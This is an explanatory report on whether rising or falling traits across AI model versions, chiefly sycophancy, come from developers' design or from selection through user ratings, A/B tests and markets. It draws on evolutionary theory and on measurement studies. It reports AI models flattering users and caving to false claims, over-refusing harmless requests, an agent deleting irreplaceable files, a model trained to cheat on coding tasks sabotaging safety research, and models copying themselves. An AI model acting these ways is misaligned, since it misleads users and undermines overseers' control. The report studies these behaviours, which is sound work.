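# Separating selection effects from deliberate design changes in trends across deployed AI models

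## What can make a trait more or less common among deployed AI models?

Companies that offer AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, regularly replace the language models behind them. Each released model is a version, and a developer's successive versions form a lineage. Versions differ in skill and in behavior, such as how readily they flatter, how often they refuse, and how much damage they risk when acting on a user's computer. A measurable behavioral tendency like these is a trait. When a trait becomes more common from one version to the next, the developer may have intended the increase, which makes it a design change. The trait may also have spread by selection, which happens when people keep, copy or use variants with the trait more than variants without it. Other causes are possible too, and people outside the company can rarely tell which one was responsible.

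Take an invented case. Testers put questions to an assistant in which the user has got something wrong, and they count how often the assistant agrees. The spring version agrees in 30% of the tests and the autumn version in 40%. The testers publish the two figures and little else. (The rise is made up. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which plots the sycophancy of many models against their release dates, reports only a small and statistically insignificant upward trend since 2024.)

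### How a version reaches the public

Most modern models go through much the same training sequence, according to *Don't Blame The Preferences* by Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The developer first trains a base model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Anthropic, in an account it calls the persona selection model, describes this base model as a simulator of many characters, including real people, fictional ones and earlier AI systems.

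Post-training then narrows this range to one assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI says it tries to reward correctness, helpfulness, safety and answers that users like, among other things. The relative weight of the signals shapes the model's behaviour. Many developers also use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

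An update usually combines many small adjustments, which engineers test separately and then merge into one candidate version. The candidate goes through automated tests, safety checks and trials by staff. In an A/B test, a small number of users receive the candidate, and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of everyone else. If the results look good, the company releases the candidate with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it can change quickly without retraining the model. The company eventually retires the older version, and outsiders can then no longer test it unless the company keeps a snapshot available. A model can go through several such updates under the same product name. For example, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

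### Three traits

Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user beyond what the facts or good judgement support. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a case where someone hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

The refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of requests that a model declines. Some refusals are sensible, but a model that will not explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program is over-refusing, because the request is harmless.

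Agentic risk-taking means that a model acting through tools takes harmful, irreversible or unauthorised steps. For example, an agent told to free some disk space might delete the only copy of a project.

### Routes through the developer

The simplest explanation of the ten-point change is that the developer wanted it. Perhaps customers complained that the spring version corrected trivial errors, and managers asked for one that let more errors pass. A well-documented deliberate change went in the opposite direction, toward less sycophancy. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how Anthropic built artificial relationship-advice scenarios to train Claude Opus 4.7, which then showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on such questions. Anthropic does not attribute any particular share of the drop to the new data, because many things change between generations and it had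 no version that lacked only this data. Its stated aim is good evidence that it intended the drop, but weaker evidence that the new data caused it.

The rise may instead be a by-product of another change, such as training a model to sound friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models to sound warmer, and error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. Their summary of the work (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) reports a 40% increase in validating users' false beliefs. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) explains that they had an original and a warm version of each model. Comparing these versions shows the effect of the retraining, which is never visible in a comparison of two commercial releases.

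Other changes can have the same effect. Zewe reports in MIT News that researchers at MIT and Penn State often found more agreement in long conversations when a model remembered the user. Yang and colleagues found that agreement with users' opinions rose 11.7 points in OLMo 3, an open model, during a last stage of training that rewards verifiable answers. The cause of that increase is unknown, but it is about as large as the rise in the invented example. Training can have by-products in agents too. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research.

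A third possibility is that user ratings rewarded agreement in training, which would be a case of feedback selection. If people press thumbs-up slightly more often when the assistant takes their side, and those ratings feed a reward signal, each round of training makes agreement slightly more likely, even though nobody at the company asked for it. OpenAI suspects that a new reward signal based on user ratings contributed to the excessive flattery of its April 2025 GPT-4o update.

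How much such ratings contribute in general is less clear than many writers on sycophancy assume. Yang and colleagues tested three families of open models after every stage of training. Before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages and measured two forms of sycophancy separately. Every base model deferred to claims in the question. Giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every post-trained model. The two findings are compatible, since post-training includes the fine-tuning that Yang and colleagues blame. But the models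 are small (3 to 8 billion parameters) and their preference training used fixed datasets, so neither study shows what a live stream of ratings does to a commercial assistant. Yang and colleagues also scored the training data against a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy. The preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data did favor sycophancy, even if other stages contributed more.

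An A/B test can produce the ten points with no such push in training. Four candidates for the autumn release might differ in agreeableness more or less by accident, and the developer might ship the most agreeable one because users come back to it more often. The Decoder relays New York Times reporting that a GPT-4o candidate won its tests this way, despite a warning from the team responsible for tone. Managers still make the final decision, so one could dispute whether this counts as selection.

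### Routes through users and rivals

Users can also choose between models after release, which is called market selection. Suppose the developer offers two models all summer, one at 30% and one at 40%, and users gradually move to the more agreeable one. The developer retires the other, and the remaining model becomes the autumn version. If the testers average over all models in use, weighted by traffic, their figure rises as users switch, even if the developer retires neither model.

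*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how far selection can shift a trait. Twenty agents that differed only in their system prompts solved arithmetic problems, and mutated copies of successful agents' prompts replaced the prompts of agents that went bankrupt. In a market that paid for accuracy, the agents reached 94%. In one that charged for each token, the unit of text a model produces, accuracy fell to 10% because the terse agents that survived got the sums wrong. No agent knew the payment rule. The experiment is a long way from real assistants, but it includes a comparison population without selection, which no real market offers. It also shows that a trait can become more or less common because it is linked to another trait that the market rewards. Users who pick a model for its speed or warmth could make sycophancy more common without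 caring about it.

The autumn version may also have acquired the trait from a rival company's model. Developers often fine-tune on text that other companies' models wrote. A sizeable part of the fine-tuning data that Yang and colleagues studied came from frontier models that had themselves undergone preference training, and the upstream influence can't be traced. So users' ratings at one company could shape another company's model through what looks like an ordinary choice of data. Traits can also spread more slowly through the public internet, where people post and discuss the chatbot conversations that strike them, and later base models learn from the text.

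Some evidence suggests that traits shift as people copy models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examines the two million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and reports a strong drift towards English among models adapted from others. The paper attributes the drift to market pressure. But people type a model's supported languages into a form, and sycophancy may not pass from model to model as neatly.

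### Rises without any change in a model

If testers sample real conversations, a change in the mix of users is enough to change how common a trait appears. In Anthropic's sample of conversations where people sought personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic in 9% overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when the user did not. An assistant that attracts more users who ask about relationships or push back will therefore score worse on average, even if it answers each of them exactly as before.

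A change in the test can also make a trait look more or less common. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same prompts to four assistants through the public website and through the programming interface that developers use. ChatGPT was sycophantic in 81.6% of cases on the website and 63.6% through the interface. DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, was more sycophantic through the interface (68.3%) than on the website (60.5%). A tester who switched modes between spring and autumn could therefore report a rise or fall of more than ten points. Results also depend on the choice of questions and the script of the conversation. Klem and Peters note that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one benchmark and the least on another. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement of a personal choice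 fell from 85% to 30% from one turn to the next when the user's mood went from joy to despair.

Results from an identical test can still be misread. Yao and colleagues point out that a model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts it by at least the original answer's lead, which is the log-probability of that answer minus the log-probability of the one the user suggests. If the autumn version has smaller leads but users' claims shift it no more than they shifted the spring version, it will still change its answers more often.

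### Telling the routes apart

The two published figures fit all eight stories. Other evidence would not.

| Route | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The developer wanted it | Targets or training data for the trait that date from before the release |
| By-product | The rise appears when the developer makes the other change alone, with no user ratings in training |
| User ratings in training | The rise shrinks when the developer repeats the training without the ratings |
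| A/B test | The losing candidates score nearer 30% |
| Users moving between models | Each model scores as it did before, while traffic shifts |
| Copying | The trait appears in the rival's model first, and the rise shrinks without the borrowed text |
| Different mix of users | Both versions score alike on the same kind of conversation |
| Different test | Both versions score alike with the same questions, grader and access mode |

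An outsider can check the last two rows if a snapshot of the spring version survives. Checking most of the others requires discarded candidates, repeated training runs or traffic logs, which the developer holds. Several routes may also have contributed at once. OpenAI's early view of its GPT-4o update was that changes that had each looked beneficial alone made the model more sycophantic when combined. When changes interact like this, there may be no fact about how many of the ten points each one caused.

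### Why the cause matters

If the developer chose the extra ten points, it can remove them by restoring the spring version or rewriting the system prompt. OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o. If the increase is a by-product, removing it takes more work, because someone has to find a way to keep the warmth without the agreement, but no user feedback is pushing the trait back up in the meantime.

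After a developer corrects a trait that users like, selection will favor it again, because the same users with the same tastes rate the next candidate. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports on a study of 11 AI systems, published in the journal Science, which found that people trust and prefer an AI that justifies their convictions. According to the study, "The very feature that causes harm also drives engagement." A developer that removes the trait but leaves the ratings and A/B tests unchanged should expect it to gradually return.

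The months after OpenAI released the plainer GPT-5 in August 2025 show competition prompting a deliberate design decision, though they don't show gradual drift. GPT-5.1 followed in November with a chattier tone, which a reviewer for Vice at first found casual without being sycophantic. Then, as competitors gained ground, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" over the quality of ChatGPT. His memo asked for better personalisation, among other things, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

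## Can selection be told apart from design when developers do the selecting?

When OpenAI's rivals gained ground and its chief executive asked for better personalisation, people at the company made the choice under market pressure. Animal breeding is similar in that breeders decide which animals have offspring, yet breeds have acquired many features that no breeder planned. Several philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have therefore used evolutionary theory to debate how much developers control what their models become.

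### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (heredity), and some variants must leave more descendants or copies than others (differential propagation). The conditions do not require genes or living things. Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems meet all three. He is broadly right about commercial models, but each condition holds in an unusual way.

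Rival companies' models differ, and so do the candidates for a single release, but a company compares only a few candidates at a time and does not leave their differences to chance. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), a response to Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that engineers can partly predict what a change will do, so technology often advances in large, planned steps. In biological evolution, most steps are small and nobody plans them. When users prefer the more agreeable of two AI candidates, an engineer may have made it more agreeable on purpose.

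Hendrycks counts it as heredity when a developer adjusts an existing model or trains a new one from scratch with the old data, architecture and training environments, so a model does not have to copy itself. But a trend requires the trait in question to carry over, and it may not, as the drop in sycophancy from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 shows. Traits also pass between different companies' models when the companies borrow from one another. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more this happens, the more tangled the lines of descent become and the less natural selection explains.

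A model could propagate by gaining users, by becoming the basis for its developer's next version, or by being imitated by rivals. Lewontin's 1970 formulation, quoted by Boudry and Friederich, requires parents and offspring to contribute similarly to later generations. A commercial model can meet that requirement without passing on its behavior, because customers often stay with a brand. For example, the economist Tyler Cowen writes in Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (March 2026) that he will buy OpenAI's next generation of models if the first one pleased him.

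The Price equation, which Hendrycks calls the central equation for the evolution of traits, splits the change in a trait's average into two terms:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

z is a variant's score for the trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, and Δz is the change in score from a variant to its successor. A bar and E both denote averages, and Cov (covariance) measures how much scores and numbers of successors vary together. Suppose four candidates agree with mistaken users in 28, 32, 36 and 40% of tests, an average of 34%. The developer keeps only the 40% candidate, which adds 6 points (the first term). Further training then lowers that candidate's score to 37%, which subtracts 3 points (the second term). The released version scores 3 points above the candidates' average.

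The equation separates choosing among variants from altering them, but not intended changes from unintended ones. The developer might have picked the 40% candidate because it wanted an agreeable assistant, and the extra training might have lowered the score by accident. Lewontin's conditions don't distinguish intended from unintended changes either. Boudry and Friederich note that a population can meet those conditions even if intelligent people supply all the variation and set all the selection criteria.

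### Darwin's two kinds of selection

Darwin distinguished methodical selection from unconscious selection in the first chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859). In methodical selection, a breeder has a particular result in mind and mates animals to get it. In unconscious selection, the breeder keeps the best animals and breeds from them, and the breed changes over the generations although nobody set out to change it.

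Darwin Online compares successive wordings of a later passage, which describes a person who preserves the most useful individuals "without any thought of altering the breed". In 1869 Darwin changed "thought" to "intention" and extended the description to individuals that merely pleased their owner. The differences between individuals could be too slight for an untrained eye to notice.

Unconscious selection can also preserve traits that the breeder has no use for. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, find this point in Darwin's 1868 book on domestication. People who keep animals for one trait indirectly preserve others, which may in time set a breed apart. On their reading, methodical, unconscious and natural selection lie on a continuum.

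A developer that releases whichever candidate retains the most users resembles the second kind of breeder. Suppose it compares two candidates each month, looks only at how many users return, and builds the next month's candidates from the winner. If users return slightly more often to an assistant that takes their side, the winner will usually be a little more agreeable than the loser. After a year, the assistant may flatter users far more than it used to, even though nobody discussed flattery and each change was too small for staff to notice in casual use.

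The resemblance to a farmer who bred from his best sheep is imperfect. This developer methodically pursues retention, so its selection is unconscious only with respect to sycophancy. It can also test for sycophancy and reject a winner that fails, and it may have learned from earlier releases that flattery and retention go together, a warning the farmer rarely had.

### Does competition overrule the developer?

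Hendrycks argues that the developer's goals matter little, because a company that trains a trait out of its models may lose customers to a company that leaves it in. The models that compete best spread, whatever their developers prefer. He therefore drops the distinction between natural and artificial selection, and writes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He argues that anyone who thinks this pressure is weak has to show that AI systems will adapt slowly, vary little and face little competition. He also expects current training methods to encourage sycophancy, because people who reward a model for being right can only reward what they believe is right, and so also reward answers that repeat their mistakes.

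This argument is better suited to predicting which models will dominate in the long run than to explaining a change between two versions. A manager who makes an assistant chattier for fear of losing customers still intends the change, and competition explains why. Hendrycks also mainly forecasts how future agents will behave. His historical evidence concerns the shift from rule-based programs to less transparent neural networks, and he does not measure trends in assistants' traits.

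Boudry and Friederich reply that the outcome of selection depends on who selects and for what. They compare AI development to domestication, which biologists usually define by human control over reproduction. Breeders made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from mating. Those dogs met Lewontin's conditions, but nobody could have predicted their temperament without knowing what the breeders wanted. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release. Competition need not make the results worse. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demanded it.

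The domestication argument allows for plenty of unplanned change. Boudry and Friederich accept that competing companies can together produce results none of them intended. They also compare today's developers, who understand little of what happens inside their models, to breeders before modern genetics, whose crops sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS. Its abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from open environments and human control erodes. The three researchers fear that AI development is moving from the first towards the second. One of their reasons, according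 to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is that farmers selected for traits that left animals as easy to control as before, while developers select for cognitive ability, which may make models harder to control.

Another of their reasons, which Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, bears more directly on trends between versions. They argue that selection acts at several stages. A company may select for docility, and the platforms that later offer its model may select for engagement. When developers publish a model for anyone to copy and modify, users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants spread. The three authors think this looks more like ecology than husbandry.

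Boudry answers that selection by many people with different tastes is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds, often through unconscious decisions. This is a good reply to the claim that AI already evolves blindly, but it also implies that a trait can become common through many people's choices even when none of them wanted that. Boudry counts sycophancy among the results of domestication, because companies, regulators and consumers all press for helpful and obedient systems.

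Boudry condensed his case into a comment, published in PNAS in July 2026, which argued that the paper overstated how close AI is to dangerous Darwinian evolution. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting. They added that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex system only by its outward behavior and their tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for millennia, choosing dogs by what they could see without knowing any genetics.

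Both sides seem right about this, and the point applies to everyday traits as well as catastrophes. A developer that judges candidate models by their behavior selects on whatever its tests and ratings measure, and other traits can get through unexamined. The disagreement over self-copying matters less for ordinary assistants because companies still decide which versions to release.

Cowen is the least worried of these writers. In his account, a model "reproduces" when it satisfies a customer, whose money helps pay for its successors. This favors both useful and sycophantic models. He says both effects already appear in the data, though he cites none. He considers the pressures on consumer models relatively benign but worries more about military buyers, because they would favor extreme obedience. If he is right, the direction of market pressure depends on the customer, and two products built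 on the same base model could develop opposite traits.

### Selection among patterns inside a model

Selection can act at a finer level than whole models. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures". Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a behavioral selection model in which a pattern inside an AI system persists if it causes behavior that gets the pattern selected.

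Suppose a model in training has two such patterns. One compares the user's claim with what the model has learned about the subject, and the other picks up signs of what the user hopes to hear. Both lead to the same answer when the user is right, so a good rating strengthens both. But they lead to different answers when the user is wrong, and if raters prefer the flattering answer even slightly more often, training gradually strengthens the second pattern at the expense of the first. The developer may want accuracy, but that makes no difference unless it changes the ratings, the training data or the choice of candidate.

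The same reasoning covers traits that developers want. A developer that rewards polite correction of errors selects for patterns that produce it. Selection therefore helps explain how a trait takes hold, but whether anyone intended the trait is a separate question.

### Two questions and four cells

Developers select on purpose, and they also set up ratings and targets whose effects they do not foresee. Two narrower questions are therefore more useful than asking whether a trend came from selection or design. The first is whether the developer aimed at the trait. The second is whether the change depended on user feedback or uptake, such as ratings, usage figures or people's choice of model.

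| | The change depended on user feedback or uptake | The change did not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer aimed at the trait** | Design in response to the market | Design independent of the market |
| **The developer did not aim at it** | Unintended selection | By-product |

Company records can help answer the first question. Early targets, training data, or a test for the trait that candidate models had to pass would suggest that the developer aimed for it. Another test is whether the developer would have counted it as a failure if the trait had stayed the same. The second question is how much the trait would have changed without the feedback or uptake, all else equal. If it would have changed half as much, for example, the change is due partly to selection and partly to design.

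*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of system prompts, reward models, merged models and other components. The records are meant to help regulators judge when an AI system could start to evolve. They would also help place a change in the grid, particularly if they included the reasons for each decision.

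OpenAI's push for better personalisation is an example of design in response to the market.

Anthropic's training of Opus 4.7 against sycophancy in relationship advice looks like a design choice independent of the market. The company did have information from users, because it had measured sycophancy in real conversations, but that is different from rewarding the answers users liked. Users' ratings might well have favored more sycophantic answers.

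GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was probably a case of unintended selection, if OpenAI is right to suspect a reward signal based on user ratings. Unintended selection also includes traits that spread alongside something users want, such as sycophancy in a model that people choose for its speed. Hendrycks reproduces a stricter definition from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which requires the trait itself to help cause the variant's success. That definition would exclude the fast model's sycophancy. The broader one is easier to apply to trends, because usage figures alone don't show which feature attracted people.

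Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to sound warmer, and the models also became more sycophantic. The extra sycophancy is a by-product, because they were training only for warmth and no users chose between the versions. Some by-products are selected during training. If an automatic grader happens to give agreeable answers higher scores, training selects for agreement, as the behavioral selection model would predict. That change is still a by-product in the grid because users had no part in it.

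The grid does not cover apparent rises caused by a different mix of users or a different test, because the models' traits have not changed.

### Hard cases

A company can have several intentions. Suppose the training team wants accurate answers, the product team wants users to return, and a third team warns that the leading candidate model flatters people. Management releases it anyway because of its retention figures. The warning proves that someone foresaw the flattery, but not that anyone intended it. If the managers would have been just as happy with a model that retained users by being faster, the flattery is a case of unintended selection. They are still responsible for it, perhaps more than if they had known nothing, but their responsibility doesn't change what caused the trait.

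If the product team had written "challenge users less" into its goals, the change would count as design, even if half the company objected, because the people who controlled that step intended to produce the trait. When different teams control different steps, each step should be classified separately. One team might deliberately add supportive conversations to the training data, while another team's ratings unintentionally make the model agree with users even more.

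Goals can also be vague. A developer that asks for a "supportive" assistant may mean a kinder tone or fewer objections to what users say. Training examples usually show which is meant better than the word does. A rise in agreement with users' mistakes was probably part of the aim if the supportive answers in those examples leave mistakes alone, but it was not if they gently correct them.

When companies copy from each other, the answer to the second question depends on whether one looks at a single company or the whole industry. Suppose one company's user ratings make its model more agreeable, and a rival then trains on that model's answers because they're well written. Within the rival company, the rise in agreeableness is a by-product of how it chose its training data, but across the industry it is unintended selection, since it would not have happened without the first company's users.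 Both descriptions are correct, so anyone making a claim about the cause has to specify whether it concerns one lineage or all the models in use.

A developer may also discover an unplanned trait and keep it. Suppose an update makes an assistant more willing to act without asking permission, as a side effect of training it to finish long tasks. Customers like this, and the company decides to leave it alone. The original increase is still a by-product, because a later decision can't have caused it. But the trait's survival in the next version may be design. If the company would restore the trait after an update that happened to remove it, then it now aims at the trait, and keeping it is design in response to the market. If the company keeps it only because removing it would be too expensive, it has tolerated a by-product.

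## Are models becoming more sycophantic from one version to the next?

Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy is rising. Four studies from 2026 compared models released over several years. One found no significant change since 2024, one found a decline, and one found a rise in one generation that was reversed in the next. The fourth found that some sycophantic habits had faded while another had grown stronger. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured.

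### How to track a trait across versions

The usual method is to write one set of prompts and send it unchanged to every version. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) describes tests of this kind that cost a few dollars or less per model, so one person can rerun them at every release.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers on different occasions. Small samples can therefore produce a trend by luck. Suppose two versions agree with mistaken users at rates p₁ and p₂, in n independent tests each. In 95% of cases, chance shifts the measured difference by no more than about

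1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

If one version is sycophantic in 30% of tests and the next in 40%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 points with 100 tests per version and 4 points with 1,000. The ten-point rise could easily be noise in the smaller sample. Asking one question a thousand times doesn't solve the problem, because it only shows how the model handles that question.

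A raw agreement rate also mixes deference with opinion. A model may agree that Luna is the better name for a cat because the user seems to want that answer, because it favors the name, or because it answers yes to most questions. To separate these causes, Parikh gives the model 20 decisions between two defensible options, each worded both as a neutral question and as a sentence with a tag ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). Parikh also swaps the options, so the model is asked about Willow as well. The score is the share of yes answers with the tag minus the share without it. A preference for Luna or a tendency to answer yes affects both shares equally and cancels out.

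Answers then need scoring. If the prompt allows only "yes" or "no", a short program can count exact matches. For open answers, a person can read a sample and write a codebook, which language models then apply to every transcript. Parikh checks their labels against those of a human coder who has not seen them, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

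If two coders agree on 90% of transcripts and would agree on 50% by chance, their kappa is 0.8. The codes behind Parikh's main findings had kappas of 0.80 to 0.87, except for one at 0.54. The third option is to have a language model grade each answer on a scale. This works for almost any behavior, but the results depend on the grading model's standards.

### What can spoil a series

Anyone who improves a test halfway through a series of model versions can't run the new test on versions that are no longer available, so the earlier and later figures stop being comparable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models in its own study were unavailable by mid-July 2026, though much of the work could still be rechecked using 293 saved raw outputs. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) lists 63 papers that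 used GPT-3, of which 32 appeared after OpenAI had retired the model.

An old model version that is still available may have changed since its release. Parikh warns that providers alter models and their settings without notice, and that testing an old model now measures the version the provider currently serves. In 2023, such changes led to an argument over whether ChatGPT was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that it had lost abilities, but it responded differently to certain prompts and needed slightly different wording to show the same ability. Repeating a test with the same prompt can therefore show a large change where a reworded prompt would show almost none.

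Once researchers publish frozen prompts, the prompts may also end up in training data, perhaps together with a discussion of what a good answer looks like. Newer versions would then seem less sycophantic than they are. Parikh recommends adding new prompts alongside the old ones. If a version does much better on the old prompts than on equally hard new ones, it was probably trained on the old ones.

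The testing software can also bias comparisons between model generations. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* withdraws a finding about which model families were accessible, because models that write out long reasoning before answering could run past the software's time limit and look unreachable.

A change of judge can shift sycophancy scores even when the models being graded behave the same. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, used one of Google's Gemini models to grade others, then found that his software could switch to a different judge when it ran out of quota. He had not recorded which judge graded which answer. The scores show no sign of a switch, but the possible error is large. An outside judge, DeepSeek V3, graded the same answers 0.34 points lower on average on a five-point scale, while the entire rise Keough reports between two Gemini generations is 0.40 points.

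Finally, most tests use the programming interface (API). Klem and Peters attribute this to the API's scale and the control it gives over settings. Companies commonly tune their consumer apps for warmth and rapport, and apps may also remember the user. Calacci (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models with two weeks of context from 38 users. Stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a company adds memory to its app between two versions, the assistant may become more agreeable to app users without any change in API test results.

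### The balance of arguments has barely moved

The widest comparison is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University. For each of 30 decision problems, such as how much money to share with another person, they wrote two opening messages from users leaning in opposite directions. They sent all 60 messages to 54 models from eight companies, with the same system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 then counted the considerations in each reply that supported the user's leaning and those that opposed it.

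The matched comparison is between users with opposite leanings. Suppose a model always makes the same case, with 70% of its arguments in favor of sharing. Then 70% of its arguments support a generous user's view and 30% support a stingy user's, for an average of 50%. An average above 50% means the model adjusts its arguments to the person asking.

Every model did so. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but measured sycophancy has risen only slightly since 2024 (p = 0.136). If there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least that steep about one time in seven. Separate scores for flattery and open agreement show no significant trend either. Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment on users with a chatbot they had instructed to be more sycophantic. At the current pace, ordinary models would take about ten years to reach that chatbot's level.

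This is good evidence against a steep general rise in one-sided advice, but it can't rule out a slow one. Claude found no considerations on either side in 24.4% of cases, and the researchers scored these as 50%. If newer models more often reply without listing any arguments, this scoring could hide a rise. The test also covers only the first reply, so it misses models that give in later. Because it pools all the companies, a rise in one lineage could cancel out a fall in another.

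### Newer models give way less often

Parikh's tests suggest that models are becoming less sycophantic. Across 45 models, adding "right?" changed agreement by anywhere from +32 to −32 points. Within every lineage, the effect went from positive in early generations to negative in recent ones. It fell from +4 to −28 points in OpenAI's GPT models, from +7 to −32 in Claude and from +16 to −11 in Alibaba's Qwen. Results for two models released during the study matched predictions based on the trend.

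An independent model would judge only the name and score zero, not below it, because the user's hope to hear that Luna is a good name doesn't make it a worse one. The newest GPT and Claude models react to the tag far more strongly than the oldest did, but in the opposite direction.

The resistance also depends on a single word. When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", agreement rose above its level under the neutral wording in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average. Part of that increase may be reasonable, since "maybe" weakens the claim and makes it easier to accept. Still, a researcher who had tested with "maybe?" instead would have concluded that every model was sycophantic.

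Another of Parikh's studies tests models in four-turn scenes. In one, the user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous. In others, the user begs for a backdated doctor's note or wants praise for quitting a job to day-trade. The oldest third of the 38 models gave in in 43% of scenes, while models released since mid-2025 did so in 23%. A larger panel of 60 models shows the same trend. Parikh ran these tests with reasoning switched off where possible, which may not be how people use the newest models.

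*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) supports part of this. Queen and Zou repeated 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a line to the size of the effect by model release date and divided the line's value on September 30, 2026 by the effect in the original paper. A ratio of 1 means the effect is as strong as first reported, and they call a finding expired at 0.2 or less. By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings have expired, including six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception. One of the expired findings is that models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them.

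Some shrinkage is expected, because papers often become widely cited for reporting striking effects, and these tend to look smaller when someone tests them again on other models. But that doesn't explain why Parikh, who used different prompts, also found newer models less prone to give way.

### Gemini's sycophancy rose and fell back

Keough tested eight Google models from three generations of Gemini on 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy, ranging from faulty logic to demands for praise. He ran each prompt under three conditions: no extra instruction, a short instruction to correct false premises, and a longer reasoning procedure. A judge graded 8,830 answers from 1 (neutral or appropriately critical) to 5 (enthusiastic validation).

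| Generation | Average, all conditions | Average, no extra instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.43 | 1.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.83 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 1.48 | 2.01 |

Some of the rise comes from which models were included. The 2.0 group contains only Flash and Flash-Lite, while the later groups also include the larger Pro, and 2.5 Pro scored worse than 2.5 Flash. Flash alone scored 1.43, 1.71 and 1.53 across the three generations. Its score still rose and then fell, but the initial rise was 0.28 points, compared with 0.40 for the full groups. The change was most visible when users demanded praise. Without extra instructions, Flash scored 2.77 on those prompts in generation 2.0, 3.66 in 2.5 and 2.64 in 3.0.

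The main doubt concerns the grading. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was one of the eight models and received the lowest score. Keough checked for favoritism and found that it graded its own generation slightly more harshly than the others, which is reassuring. But Keough and people from his immediate circle checked the grades, so the check was less independent than one would like. He did collect all the answers within about two months, which avoids much of the drift that affects series built up over years.

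The short instruction had a larger effect than any change between model generations. It lowered the average from 2.21 to 1.16, while the largest gap between generations without the instruction was 0.74. A company could therefore undo a generation's worth of change in its app by editing the system prompt, and API tests wouldn't detect it.

### Praise may be growing

Only three of Queen and Zou's 50 findings grew stronger: a model's praise follows the user's preference, models used as judges favor their own output, and models are bad at producing random numbers.

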